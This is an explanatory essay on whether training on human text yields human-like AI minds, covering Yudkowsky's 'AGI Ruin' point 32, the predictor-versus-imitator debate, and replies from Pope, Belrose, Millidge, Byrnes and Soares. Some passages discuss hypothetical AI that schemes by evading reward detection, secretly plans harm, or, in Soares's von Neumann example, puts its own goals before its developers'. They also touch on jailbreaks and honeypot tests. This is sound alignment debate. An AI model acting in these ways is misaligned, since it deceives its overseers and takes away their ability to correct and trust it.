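# Does training on human text produce a human-like mind? Yudkowsky's point 32 and the optimists' reply

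## What point 32 claims, and Yudkowsky's argument for it

Language models such as GPT-4 and Claude learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their builders intend, have long disagreed about whether this makes the models think like people or care about what people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, gave one of the best-known negative answers in June 2022. It is point 32, on learning from human words, of the 43 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which explains why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with at least a human's breadth of ability) to kill everyone. The AI researchers Quintin Pope, Nora Belrose and Beren Millidge disagree and hold that training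 on human text gives a model human concepts and a good part of human values.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network processes a huge amount of text, mostly written by humans. At each position, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next. A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable.

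Gradient descent reduces the loss. If the model gave the true token probability *p*, the loss is −log₂ *p* bits, which is zero when *p* is 1, one bit when *p* is one half, and two bits when *p* is a quarter. For a given prediction, the loss depends only on which token comes next, not on how the author came to choose it.

In the next phase, post-training, developers have the model imitate chosen examples of good answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, whether or not a human would have behaved that way. The score may come from human raters or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. People disagree about how much these later stages change. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how readers dismissed them as extra layers on a machine that still basically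 predicts tokens. It replies that this confuses levels, because on the level where an AI predicts the next token, a human predicts the next bit of sense data.

### The claims inside point 32

Yudkowsky starts by observing that words "only trace our real thoughts." Someone who catches a ball or thinks of an idea for a proof can report very little of how it happened, and the explanation they give afterwards may look nothing like the process it explains. This is hard to dispute. He adds that words are not an "AGI-complete data representation", which means roughly that a record of everything people ever wrote would leave out much of what a general intelligence needs, at least in the form a mind uses.

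Yudkowsky's next claim is about data. Imitation learning needs a target to copy. Text provides the next token as a target but provides none for the thinking behind it, so the hidden parts of thought, in Yudkowsky's words, "can't be put in any dataset". He says that they are not exposed for *direct* imitation. The qualifier matters because text is still evidence of the thought behind it, and a good enough learner could infer the thought from the text.

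His conclusion depends on that possibility. Training a powerful system entirely on human words is "hard and probably impossible", he writes, unless the system is strong enough "to contain inner intelligences figuring out the humans". An inner intelligence is presumably some part of the network that reasons in a general way about who is writing and what that person will write next. Such a system might be very capable, but in Yudkowsky's view it would be reasoning about people rather than really imitating human thought. On this view, engineers can't get a machine that is both powerful and safely human in its thinking by training it on human text.

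Yudkowsky limits the claim to systems trained "entirely" on imitation. No leading model of 2026 was trained that way, so none is a direct counterexample. The exception for systems that contain inner intelligences also makes the claim nearly impossible to refute by ability alone. If a model trained only on text turned out to be brilliant, Yudkowsky could reply that it must contain such intelligences. To test that reply, someone would have to look at how the model gets its answers.

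The phrase people tend to remember, that the AI is "utterly alien on a staggering scale", comes from point 33, not point 32. In point 33, Yudkowsky says that the AI's thoughts are not built up from the concepts people use. His example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose contents he calls "very likely, incredibly alien". Both points are in the part of the list about seeing inside AI systems, and readers often conflate them.

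Someone could accept point 32 but reject point 33. A network might predict authors by drawing inferences from clues in a way no human does, and still sort the world into debts, promises and trees because the text is about those things.

It helps to distinguish a system's ability, internal workings, concepts and values. *Ability* covers how well the system performs and whether human performance sets a ceiling. *Internal workings* are the steps by which it gets from input to output. *Concepts* are the categories in which it represents the world. *Values* are what guides its behaviour. Point 32 is about ability and internal workings, and point 33 adds concepts, but neither mentions values. A model could represent what people value without that representation guiding its behaviour, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Yudkowsky makes his case about values elsewhere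 in the list, largely through a comparison with evolution that Pope disputes.

### A split verdict at DeepMind

Two months after the list appeared, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, rated each of its points from "agree" to "disagree". They did so anonymously and for themselves, not for the company. Vika (2022), in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans*, later collected the results with the team's other posts on how AI might go wrong. (Vika is the forum name of Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist there.)

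Points 32 and 33 were among those that divided the team most. On point 32, one member objected that typical alignment plans don't assume that the AI is "imitating human thought". If so, the point could be true without undermining many plans, since few of them depend on such imitation. One member disagreed with point 33 because the natural abstraction hypothesis seemed likely to be true. This is the idea that the world falls into certain useful categories, which any capable learner will tend to find.

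The form had a single rating for both whether team members agreed with a statement and how much they thought it mattered for the danger from AI. Members often agreed with a statement but doubted that it mattered much, and the team wrote afterwards that two scores would have been better. The split on point 32 may therefore reflect disagreement about the claim's importance as well as its truth.

One respondent explained the doubt about point 33 more fully in the discussion that followed. They expected plenty of alien concepts wherever AI far surpasses people, as with AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. But humans are very good at language, and GPT-3 was only somewhat better than people at it in some respects and worse in others, so a good chunk of what went on inside GPT-3 should translate into something people can understand. The respondent thought this made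 a real difference to how hard alignment would be, because a model might have, among its stranger concepts, an ordinary one for "am I deceiving the humans" that researchers could hope to find.

Another participant, who agreed with much of what the team had written, thought it was most likely wrong about this. Plants and body tissues make complicated decisions through very slow electrical signals, and most people wouldn't call that thinking. An AI that runs vastly faster than a brain might come to be to humans what humans are to plants. This is a reason to expect strange concepts from an AI that has been running for what amounts to a thousand years of its own time. It is a much weaker reason to expect them from a model that has just been trained on human text, which was the subject of Yudkowsky's remark about GPT-3.

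### "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators"

Point 32 is a few sentences long and comes with almost no argument. The fuller argument came in April 2023, when Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, took on a belief that was common at the time: a system trained on human text can't get smarter than the humans who wrote it. (GPT is OpenAI's name for its series of language models.)

Yudkowsky begins with a list that is probably somewhere on the internet, in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, then the first prime, then the second. One such line would be 8633, 89, 97. Whoever wrote it only had to pick two primes and multiply them, which is quick. A model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and must factorise it to predict 89. This is tedious with small numbers, and when the primes are hundreds of digits long, no published method lets an ordinary computer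 factorise their product in any practical time. Yudkowsky says GPT won't manage it for large primes. He uses the example only to show that predicting a text can take far more intelligence than producing it.

The same asymmetry appears in ordinary text. A scientist writing a results section or a journalist writing a news story only has to record what happened, but a model would predict the text better if it could work out what happened beforehand. A writer may also spend hours on a paragraph that the model has to predict token by token, with a fixed number of computing steps for each token.

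Predicting human text also requires predicting mistakes. Suppose a pupil adds 27 and 15, forgets to carry the one, and writes 32. The pupil is bad at sums, but a model that predicts "32" must have learned from earlier lines that this pupil forgets to carry. Yudkowsky says that GPTs learn to predict human errors, which is different from learning to make them. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone so well that she can play them on stage, mistakes included. Playing the mistakes correctly doesn't mean she is as error-prone as the person she plays.

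In what Yudkowsky calls his simplest example, someone asks you to make up random words, and you say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." He imagines a mind that hears the first three words, has perhaps read everything you ever posted on social media, and gives a 20% probability to "mongo" coming next. He says GPTs are nowhere near this.

A predictor that gives "mongo" a 20% chance has a loss of −log₂ 0.2, or about 2.3 bits. One that can predict only that a nonsense word is coming, and spreads its probability evenly over, say, 10,000 plausible inventions, gives "mongo" a chance of 0.0001 and has a loss of about 13.3 bits. (A made-up word usually spans several tokens, but the losses on the tokens add up to the loss on the word.) The two would do equally well if the task were to produce a passable nonsense word. But training would reward the first predictor, whose loss is 11 bits lower because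 it gives a higher probability to the particular word that this person said.

Yudkowsky draws two conclusions from this, and they are not equally secure. The first, about ability, is that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches the human level. The second, about internal workings, is that "it would be surprising" if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do in order to solve the task, since it is different from being a human, and harder. He points out that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip is not mostly behaving like a handaxe, with a little extra machinery for deciding which handaxe to be. Similarly, he guesses that a mind that could predict "mongo" would not mostly be a simulated human with a small adapter on top, because most of its work would be figuring out who is talking.

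The post ends with the line "GPTs are not Imitators, nor Simulators, but Predictors." The jab at simulators refers to an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who had described a language model as something like a law of physics for text, which moves a document forward one step at a time while characters come and go within it. Janus answered that a predictor with a sampling loop *is* a simulator. The loop draws a token from the model's predictions, adds it to the text, and repeats, and soon the text has a character speaking. That seems right, and any chatbot works this way. It also fits Yudkowsky's comparison to an actress, since she is always playing some character on stage.

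### What the critics granted and what they disputed

Hardly anyone in the discussion that followed argued that a model trained on human text cannot exceed human ability. One commenter came closest, with a thought experiment about chess. The commenter suggested that a GPT trained on every game humans have played, and on none played by computers, would learn to model the psychology of Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player, and would lose badly to Stockfish, a program built to win.

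Tom Shlomi replied with a version of the prime-number trick. Many records of chess games give the result before the moves. Given "white wins" at the top, a good enough predictor would have to produce moves consistent with White winning, so anyone could get it to play superhuman chess by writing that line first. The commenter conceded that a future GPT might beat the best human this way, but thought the method would be very inefficient. That objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the method would fail.

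Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, criticized the argument the day after the post appeared. He agreed that nothing caps a text predictor at human intelligence, but denied that this makes it unlikely to think like a human. Part of what a human brain does, he argued, is predict its own sensory input, and without limits on resources that task is as general and as hard as predicting the internet. He gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, which required a human brain to form a predictive model of enormous numbers of particle collisions. If an open-ended prediction task made human-like thinking unlikely, he reasoned, it would be unlikely in humans too.

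According to Kulveit, GPTs and people differ in the data they predict, their architecture and their limits, and he puts the most weight on limits. Brains and networks both have limited resources for prediction, and have to use them where they reduce error most.

Kulveit divides errors into systematic and random ones. Running the process that produced a systematic error is often the way to predict it with the least computation. For the pupil who forgets to carry, that means adding the columns and dropping the carry. The network would still need something extra to recognise which pupil it is predicting, but it would reach "32" by the same step as the pupil. Predicting random errors is like predicting lottery numbers, so a network with limited computation won't learn to do it.

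In the "mongo" case, the remarkable mind's loss is 2.3 bits only when its guess is right. If its 20% is an honest estimate, the guess is wrong four times in five, and the loss is then about 13.6 bits, assuming it spread the remaining 80% evenly over the other 9,999 words. Its average loss is therefore about 11.4 bits, against 13.3 for the predictor that guesses evenly, a saving of 1.9 bits per invented word. If such words occur once in a million tokens, this ability would lower the average loss by around two millionths of a bit per token. Gradient descent does favour it in principle, but a network with limited capacity would reduce its loss far more by learning grammar, chemistry, or how people usually argue.

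Yudkowsky answered that Kulveit had misread the comparison. He meant that being an actual human is not enough to solve the GPT task. He agreed that it would be false to call the task harder than everything a brain could possibly be described as doing, but said he had not claimed that. He described the post as saying "Nope" to people who think a system trained to imitate human text can't become smarter than the text.

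That defends the conclusion about ability, which Kulveit had already granted, but not the sentence about human-like thinking being surprising. Kulveit continued to say that parts of the reasoning were invalid even where the conclusion was true. The argument resumed when users of the forum LessWrong reviewed *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* in a retrospective on posts from 2023. One reviewer thought the post conflated the obvious claim that the training task is a prediction task with the disputed claim that the trained network *is* a predictor and not an imitator. The same reviewer pointed out that difficulty is a distraction here, because if a different task leads to different thinking, it hardly matters which task is harder. Another user defended the narrow reading, in which the task is merely harder than performing at a human level, and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant this.

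Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was closer to Yudkowsky. He agreed that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and he expected it to think in ways very unlike humans. But he thought we can't tell from the loss whether the model is clever first and good at predicting people as a result, or whether much of its cleverness comes from predicting, step by step, how people think.

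Christiano proposed comparing two ways of getting a model to predict the outcome of a news story. One is to ask for the outcome directly. The other is to have the model predict a person reasoning step by step about the story, and use that person's conclusion. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from human steps that it has copied, and those steps work for the model for the same reason that they work for people. Christiano thought each method would do better in some ways. A model has a great deal of tacit knowledge about news stories that no person has, but he thought copying human steps was the most useful way to apply it to most economically valuable work. The copying would hardly matter in the limit of perfect prediction, but he expected AI to transform the world well before that point, so experiments are needed to settle the question.

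Christiano also explained why we can infer little about a system from the difficulty of a task it performs imperfectly. In his example, you play rock paper scissors after seeing your opponent's move in strongly encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But it's easy to ignore the encrypted move and win a third of the time. Every real language model is somewhere between a player who does that and a perfect one, and we can't tell where from the form of the loss function.

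The 2023 post makes a strong case about ability but a weak one about internal workings. A network can lower its loss by inferring what produced the text or by copying patterns in it. Which method a network of limited size learns, or what mixture of the two, depends on what is easy for it to learn. Nearly all of Yudkowsky's examples are cases where only inference could succeed, and actual models mostly fail at them.

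One LessWrong reviewer called the question of a GPT trained only on human text "academic in 2024", because developers had by then added synthetic data and reinforcement learning. That is too dismissive, since pretraining still comes first and supplies much of what the later stages build on. But reinforcement learning can separately push a network away from human ways of working. When the score depends only on whether the program runs or the proof is valid, a method no person would use scores as well as a familiar one.

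## The optimists' case and the pessimists' answers

Pope, Belrose and Millidge argue mostly about values, which point 32 doesn't address. Their arguments are still relevant to it, because they think today's training methods and the human text used in training make an alien mind unlikely.

The optimists' most detailed reply, Pope's (2023) *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, went claim by claim through an interview Yudkowsky had given on the Bankless podcast, rather than through the numbered list. Yudkowsky called the post "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He was surprised that anyone would respond to an unscripted interview for a lay audience, and suggested picking an item from the list instead. Pope had done that seven months earlier, in a post against point 16, where Yudkowsky uses human evolution to argue that training an AI hard on a goal won't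 make it want that goal. That post had attracted less than a twentieth as many comments as the podcast reply got in a day.

Pope offered, as his strongest point, a passage on whether current AI improves itself. Yudkowsky answered that Pope had misunderstood him and that he had meant only that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs it. This answer didn't address evolution, the topic on which Pope had said he would be most interested in a response.

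Belrose and Pope published the essay "AI is easy to control" in November 2023 on a new website called AI Optimists. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Pope's estimate of "doom" in March had been around 5%. Much of the argument that followed was with Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI built like a brain might work. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) quoted the essay at length and disagreed with much of it. Millidge made a related case in posts on a personal blog.

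### How many kinds of mind can training produce?

On the podcast, Yudkowsky asked listeners to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny corner. Pope thinks this picture is extremely misleading. Data with a great many dimensions almost never fill the space evenly. They cluster along thin strands with vast gaps between them, and he expects the minds anyone could build in the near future to cluster the same way.

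Pope cites two experiments on neural networks. In one, researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) while varying only 40 quantities. In the other, researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and the combination worked without retraining. He concludes that once developers have chosen a learning method and training data, the resulting mind can't vary much.

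He then argues that language models resemble us in both how they learn and what they learn from. Brains and language models both learn mainly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning on top. The researchers who arrived at this method were mostly looking for whatever did well at language, not trying to copy the brain, and Pope takes this as a sign that few methods work. The data are mostly human text, much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

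The two experiments compare networks with other networks. They suggest that a model trained in Beijing may resemble one trained in San Francisco, but they don't test whether either resembles a person. A low number of dimensions also doesn't mean that minds are close together. Two points on a one-dimensional line can be any distance apart, and 40 dials with ten settings each allow 10⁴⁰ combinations. The optimists' case therefore depends mostly on the claim that brains and language models learn alike.

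Byrnes disputes that claim. After pretraining, a language model outputs its predictions directly. A person listening to someone else also predicts the next sound, but to make that sound they have to send commands to their own mouth, and there is no straightforward way to turn the prediction into those commands. People imitate each other because they want to, having been rewarded for it in the past, whereas a pretrained model imitates mechanically, without wanting anything.

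Byrnes also points out that a brain rewires itself as it works. When someone stares into space for ten minutes thinking about a hard science question, the slight changes to their brain in the first five minutes are essential to their thinking in the next five. The language models he was describing keep their weights fixed while they reason.

These differences are real, and they support Yudkowsky's view about internal workings. They are weaker evidence against the idea that a model picks up human concepts, since two very different learners can learn the same categories from the same material. Pope's point about data therefore holds up better than his point about method.

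Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, was far more confident than that. In a written dialogue with Ronny Fernandez in December 2023 about what sorts of minds machine learning is likely to find, he put the odds at more than 100 to 1 against alignment by default "in the very strongest sense". He cited his knowledge of possible mind designs and of the shortcuts gradient descent can find. A shortcut here would be something simpler than human values that earns the same score in training. Pope's stitched networks don't rule that out, because all of them could have found the same shortcut.

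### Evolution and ice cream

Natural selection favoured whatever spread our ancestors' genes, yet it produced a species that likes ice cream and uses contraception. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that optimising an AI very hard for one thing can produce an AI that wants something else.

Pope replies that evolution never directly shaped what people want. He divides any learning system into three levels. The top level is the instructions for how learning works, which are the genome in a person and the training code in an AI. The middle level is what the system has learned, stored in the connections between neurons or in the weights of a network. The bottom level is the moment-to-moment activity that applies this learning to the current situation.

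Evolution worked on the top level, and each child had to learn the contents of the middle level from scratch. Gradient descent works directly on the middle level, which contains an AI's knowledge and values. Pope compares evolution to someone trying to land a plane at a particular airport who can only choose the shape of the fuselage at takeoff. Ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution couldn't have attached a desire to it. An AI, he says, will presumably have a concept of human values while it is still being trained.

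Ancestors who ate sugar, fat and salt tended to have more children, so people today have brain circuits that reward eating those things. When someone eats ice cream, the reward makes them more inclined to eat it again. Pope thinks the usual account, in which humans were "trained" on honey and gazelle and then went wrong when "deployed" into a world with ice cream, confuses evolution with learning within a lifetime. In his view, modern people are new learners who have been rewarded for eating ice cream since childhood, so it is no surprise that they like it.

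His lesson for AI is "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He adds that this isn't necessarily easy, because developers often use learned reward functions, and nobody knows exactly what those functions reward.

With that qualification, part of the analogy still holds. By Pope's own account, people like ice cream because their reward circuits respond to sugar and fat, which used to be a good sign of nourishing food but no longer are. Similarly, a developer may want a working program but score the model only on whether its program passes the tests. Developers, however, can watch what the model does and quickly change how they score it.

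Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, again argued from evolution. He imagined someone who had bred squirrels to reproduce well and was pleased with the results so far. He argued that the absence of birth control among these squirrels is no evidence that smarter ones wouldn't invent it. Pope replied in the comments that what happened in evolution happened for reasons specific to evolution, most of which have no counterpart in machine learning.

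Some who disagreed with Pope elsewhere supported him on this. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the alignment researcher Sam Marks agreed that evolution is a misleading guide to many parts of the problem, meaning that we can learn little from our species' history about how a trained network will behave in new situations. Even if evolution is poor evidence for pessimism, that isn't evidence for optimism, which would have to come from the networks themselves.

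### Predicting text and wanting to predict it

Yudkowsky also gave listeners a guess about what a system trained very hard to predict humans would end up liking, though he called the guess primitive and unreliable. He suggested that it might like tiny things that technically count as human and are much easier to predict than real humans, in which case a powerful AI would have no use for us.

Pope replies that these models predict text without having prediction as a goal. Water reduces its gravitational energy by running downhill, but it doesn't dig out lakebeds in order to fall further. People's brains constantly predict what they are about to see, yet hardly anyone sits in a dark room to make the predictions come true more often. And if a prompt tells a GPT model that it can influence which texts go into its future training data, the model picks texts that suit the character the prompt describes,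 rather than simply the most predictable ones.

Pope later decided he had overclaimed about people. Some of the brain's reward signals may track something like predictability, and a person who often comes to harm in unpredictable places may start to dislike unpredictability itself. He still thought few people care much about predictability.

The test with prompts is decent evidence about the models of 2023, and I know of no pessimist reply that shows a language model wanting low loss. But the argument also weakens the optimists' case. Byrnes observes that a pretrained model has no built-in distinction between expecting the next token to be "a" and wanting it to be "a". If so, a model that continues a story about a kind nurse with more kindness doesn't necessarily want to be kind, just as a model that predicts well doesn't necessarily want to predict well. Pope can't use the difference between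 doing and wanting to dismiss alien desires without also applying it to kind behaviour.

### Are human values easy to learn?

Belrose and Pope argue that human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them. They conclude that a model would also learn them early, well before it could do anything catastrophic.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (Millidge, 2023) gives a reason why text in particular should be enough. It proposes that human values are mainly linguistic concepts, which the brain learns through prediction and holds in a web of associations, each with a good or bad charge. Reward signals and the copying of socially approved behaviour then tie these concepts to action. If that is right, a language model learns from the same material as a person. But Millidge told one critic that it was unclear whether such values would survive a person's own reflection on them.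 He also thought alignment methods built on the idea suited only near-term systems, not an AI that is rapidly improving itself.

In May 2024 Millidge made the stronger argument that alignment is likely to generalise further than capabilities, meaning that an AI's grasp of what is good should hold up in new situations better than its skill at getting things done. Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. The part of a system that scores outcomes can be tiny, sometimes a single simple layer on top of a large model. People love to discuss values, so there is plenty of training data about them. An AI that is unsure whether something is good can assume it is bad and will generally do fine. Young children also know what they want long before they can get it.

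The example of children shows the problem with this argument. A toddler who wants a biscuit acts on a desire of their own, whereas a language model learns from text what *other* people want. Most of Millidge's reasons are good reasons to expect a model to judge human values very well, but they provide little evidence about whether it will act on those judgements.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes the opposing case. Neural network training favours simple solutions, which helps "acting smart" carry over to new situations. The post argues that this preference for simplicity does less to help "acting aligned with human values" carry over, and that the main obstacle isn't an AI's confusion about what its supervisors want.

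When a reader put Millidge's reasons to Byrnes, he was worried about a different problem, one that good generalisation doesn't help with. He was thinking of an AI that schemes in the same setting where it was trained, by being sneaky in ways the reward function doesn't detect.

### Knowing and caring

Soares, who had only skimmed the essay, said it confused the claim that an AI will be able to work out what humans want with the claim that it will care. He said the first was "never under dispute", but he thinks an AI won't care by default. According to the forum's automatic summary, Samin's *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control* makes the same objection, that an AI that has learned human values need not adopt them as its goals.

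Soares uses the mathematician John von Neumann to illustrate how thought patterns learned from a human can lead to different conclusions in something with different motives. Suppose an AI were trained on a record of a great many of von Neumann's thoughts until it reproduced his style of thinking. The AI might then reason, as he would have in its place, that it is clearly not a human, that some strange beings are trying to use it for their own ends, and that it should find out what it really wants before helping them.

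It's a good example because it grants the optimists a human-like mind and still ends badly. But it assumes that the AI has other motives to find when it looks, and Pope would ask where they came from. Soares answers that training only makes an AI pursue things that match our wishes in the situations it has met so far. He expects them to stop matching as the AI becomes more capable and meets new situations.

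Pope, writing for himself, said that Soares had misread the essay, which was about which features are easiest for a model to learn, internalise and "hook up to decision making". He argued that if human values are among the easiest, then as models improve, an aligned one will arrive before one that could destroy civilisation. Another commenter pointed out that the essay's examples showed models *evaluating* things morally, not caring about them. That criticism seems fair to me. The order in which a model learns to recognise things is evidence, but not strong evidence, of the order in which they come to guide its decisions.

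A commenter under Soares's post then asked what would convince the pessimists, short of a near-perfect reading of a network's inner workings. The commenter argued that GPT-4 does the tasks you ask it to do, as well as showing that it understands them, and that if a stranger helped you in an emergency, you would take that as some sign that they cared.

Someone replied that a good theoretical argument would be enough, and gave the example that animals care about their young because those that didn't would leave fewer descendants. The first commenter was surprised, since you can argue in the same way that models will care about whatever training selects for. The other person replied that an AI can change its circumstances, and so change the pressures that act on it.

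People disagree partly because they mean different things by "value". One forum user recalled that Pope saw values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, whereas the user had learned from Yudkowsky to think of them as a utility function, a single scale on which an agent ranks every outcome. A model that reliably helps people in ordinary conversations already has some human values in Pope's sense, but if values are like a utility function, its helpfulness is little evidence of what it would do with much more power. I think the behaviour is some evidence either way, but it is strongest for situations like those in which people have observed it.

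Byrnes has a different objection to the comparison with children. Belrose and Pope had written that parents shape children strikingly well with crude tools such as role models, rewards and punishments. Byrnes says this is almost as absurd as crediting parents for their children's four-chambered hearts. He argues that children mostly turn out kind because evolution gave them innate drives to fit in and care about others. He guesses that specifying the relevant drives would take hundreds of lines of code, and nobody knows what that code would be.

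Human feedback doesn't supply these innate drives either. When raters score a model's jokes, their scores capture an adult's sense of humour. The innate drive behind laughter is different, and probably involves hormone levels and signals deep in the brain. Byrnes adds that human feedback might well capture adult preferences, and that the optimists should argue for that directly. They could argue that a model might copy the behaviour of decent adults without having had the drives that made them decent. But they could no longer take reassurance from human childhood, because a child starts with drives that a model lacks.

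### What if developers train AI differently?

Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to state that their essay wouldn't apply if the most powerful future AI is trained in a meaningfully different way from the language models of 2023. He expects an AI more like a brain, which learns continuously from reward. He said that for AI trained much like those models, many of the optimistic claims and many of the pessimistic ones seemed plausible to him.

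One of Byrnes's examples is an AI that secretly plans to kill you. The essay says gradient descent will overwrite the plan, because the circuits that hold it could be used to improve the AI's score. Byrnes replies that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it. He guesses that the brain edits desires with a much cruder method than gradient descent, and that a brain-like AI would too.

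Belrose "flatly" denied that the arguments depend on AI being anything like a language model, and said they hold for almost any system that developers align by white-box optimisation. In this method, which nobody can use on a child, developers calculate from the network's weights how to change each one to get the behaviour they want.

This saves the claim about control but gives up the claim about human text. Developers can use white-box optimisation on a network trained only on chess positions, and no one would expect that network to have human values. The optimists have two arguments, one about how precisely developers can adjust a network and one about what it learns from people, and only the second bears on whether the result is a human-like mind.

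Marks agreed that developers have big advantages over parents: they can access the weights, control the training environment and the reward, and experiment freely. He objected to how the essay dealt with jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. The essay denies that jailbreaks show AI is hard to control. Pope had argued in March that the attack comes from the user and that ChatGPT isn't trying to jailbreak itself. He added that torture or starvation could make any decent person behave badly. This is a sensible defence of the model's character, but a weaker defence of the claim that AI is easy to control, because a jailbroken model still doesn't behave as its developer wanted.

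Byrnes would be pessimistic even if control turned out to be easy. People have always wanted machines that pursue a goal single-mindedly, and some will build one because they want the goal achieved, because they think it is wrong to make a mind that only serves, or just to see what happens. He doesn't think anyone who considers this carefully can put the risk of takeover as low as 1%.

The training data may also change, and the optimists differ here. Pope's argument relies on AI learning mostly from human text. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment in the Age of Synthetic Data*, expects that in the long run models will see real human data "rarely, if ever" and will learn instead from text that other models have written to developers' specifications. Millidge welcomes this because developers could leave out bad behaviour entirely and show the values they want in every kind of situation. They could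 also train a model on subtly false facts about the world, then watch whether it tries to exploit a loophole that doesn't exist. Soares doubts that such tricks would work for long on a capable AI, which would have many ways to tell real options from staged ones.

Synthetic text still comes from models that learned from people, so human concepts could well survive in models trained on it. Human values are less certain to survive, because developers would choose which ones to include. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests a modest version of the idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, by varying how much of their pretraining text describes AI systems that behave well or badly.

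## Do language models represent and work things out as people do?

Yudkowsky and the optimists argued mostly about models like GPT-3 and GPT-4. Since then, models have become far more capable, and researchers have studied the internal workings of some of them.

### How much of the ability comes from text

Language models are starting to push the boundaries of science, and machine intelligence is beginning to exceed human intelligence in important ways, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that a model that starts from human text can't exceed human abilities. But such models are a poor test of point 32, which is about systems trained "entirely" on human words, because they also went through reinforcement learning. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others.

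Pretraining loss shows more clearly what prediction alone contributes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of 13 OpenAI base models, which have been through pretraining only. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) that the scores are average losses per token. They use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

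overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the true token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the later model 47%. That looks like a small gain for such a large change in what the models can do. Yudkowsky responded that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on the scale (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). This fits Christiano's point that we can learn little about an imperfect predictor from the form of the loss function.

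Language models are still getting better at prediction, and faster than before. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, getting from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years. The cause is less clear. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its sample of held-out code is small. Whichever explanation is right, the data show no sign of prediction levelling off at a human standard. But because the sample is code, it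 doesn't measure how well the models predict people in conversation.

Much of the ability people notice in language models came from post-training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar loss, and Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years was almost entirely in post-training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o, which has a capability score of 127, with the reasoning model o3, which has roughly the same loss but scores 149. He attributes much of the gap to reinforcement learning. Among models whose weights anyone can download, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that capability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast (35% to 75%) as the capability of the best such models overall.

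Pachocki regards the other methods as mostly "*harnessing*" intelligence that comes from training a predictor. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This may be right, but we can't tell from the scores, because reinforcement learning could produce a gap of 22 points at equal loss either by drawing out an existing ability or by building a new one. So point 32's claim about systems trained only on words remains largely untested at the frontier. Its general doubt that text can lead to powerful systems now looks misplaced, since every one of these systems starts with pretraining on text.

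### Do models group things as people do?

Psychologists have long had methods for studying how people arrange concepts. Several groups have now applied these methods to language models, which tests point 33.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, used an odd-one-out task, in which the model picks which of three objects is least like the other two. They collected 4.7 million judgements, covering 1,854 everyday objects, from GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, an early Google model that also takes images. They then gave each object a weight on each of 66 dimensions, choosing the weights that best predicted the judgements, and did the same with judgements from people.

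Many of the dimensions were easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", and appeared in people and models alike. Using only each object's weights on these dimensions, a simple classifier correctly sorted 83% of objects into 18 categories for GPT-3.5, 78% for Gemini and 87% for people, where guessing would get about 10%. People relied more on colour and shape, with dimensions for red things and for tubular things, while the models had narrower categories, such as headwear and livestock. This difference may be partly because people saw pictures while GPT-3.5 read descriptions. The models had the same number of dimensions as people only because the researchers chose 66 to match the human total.

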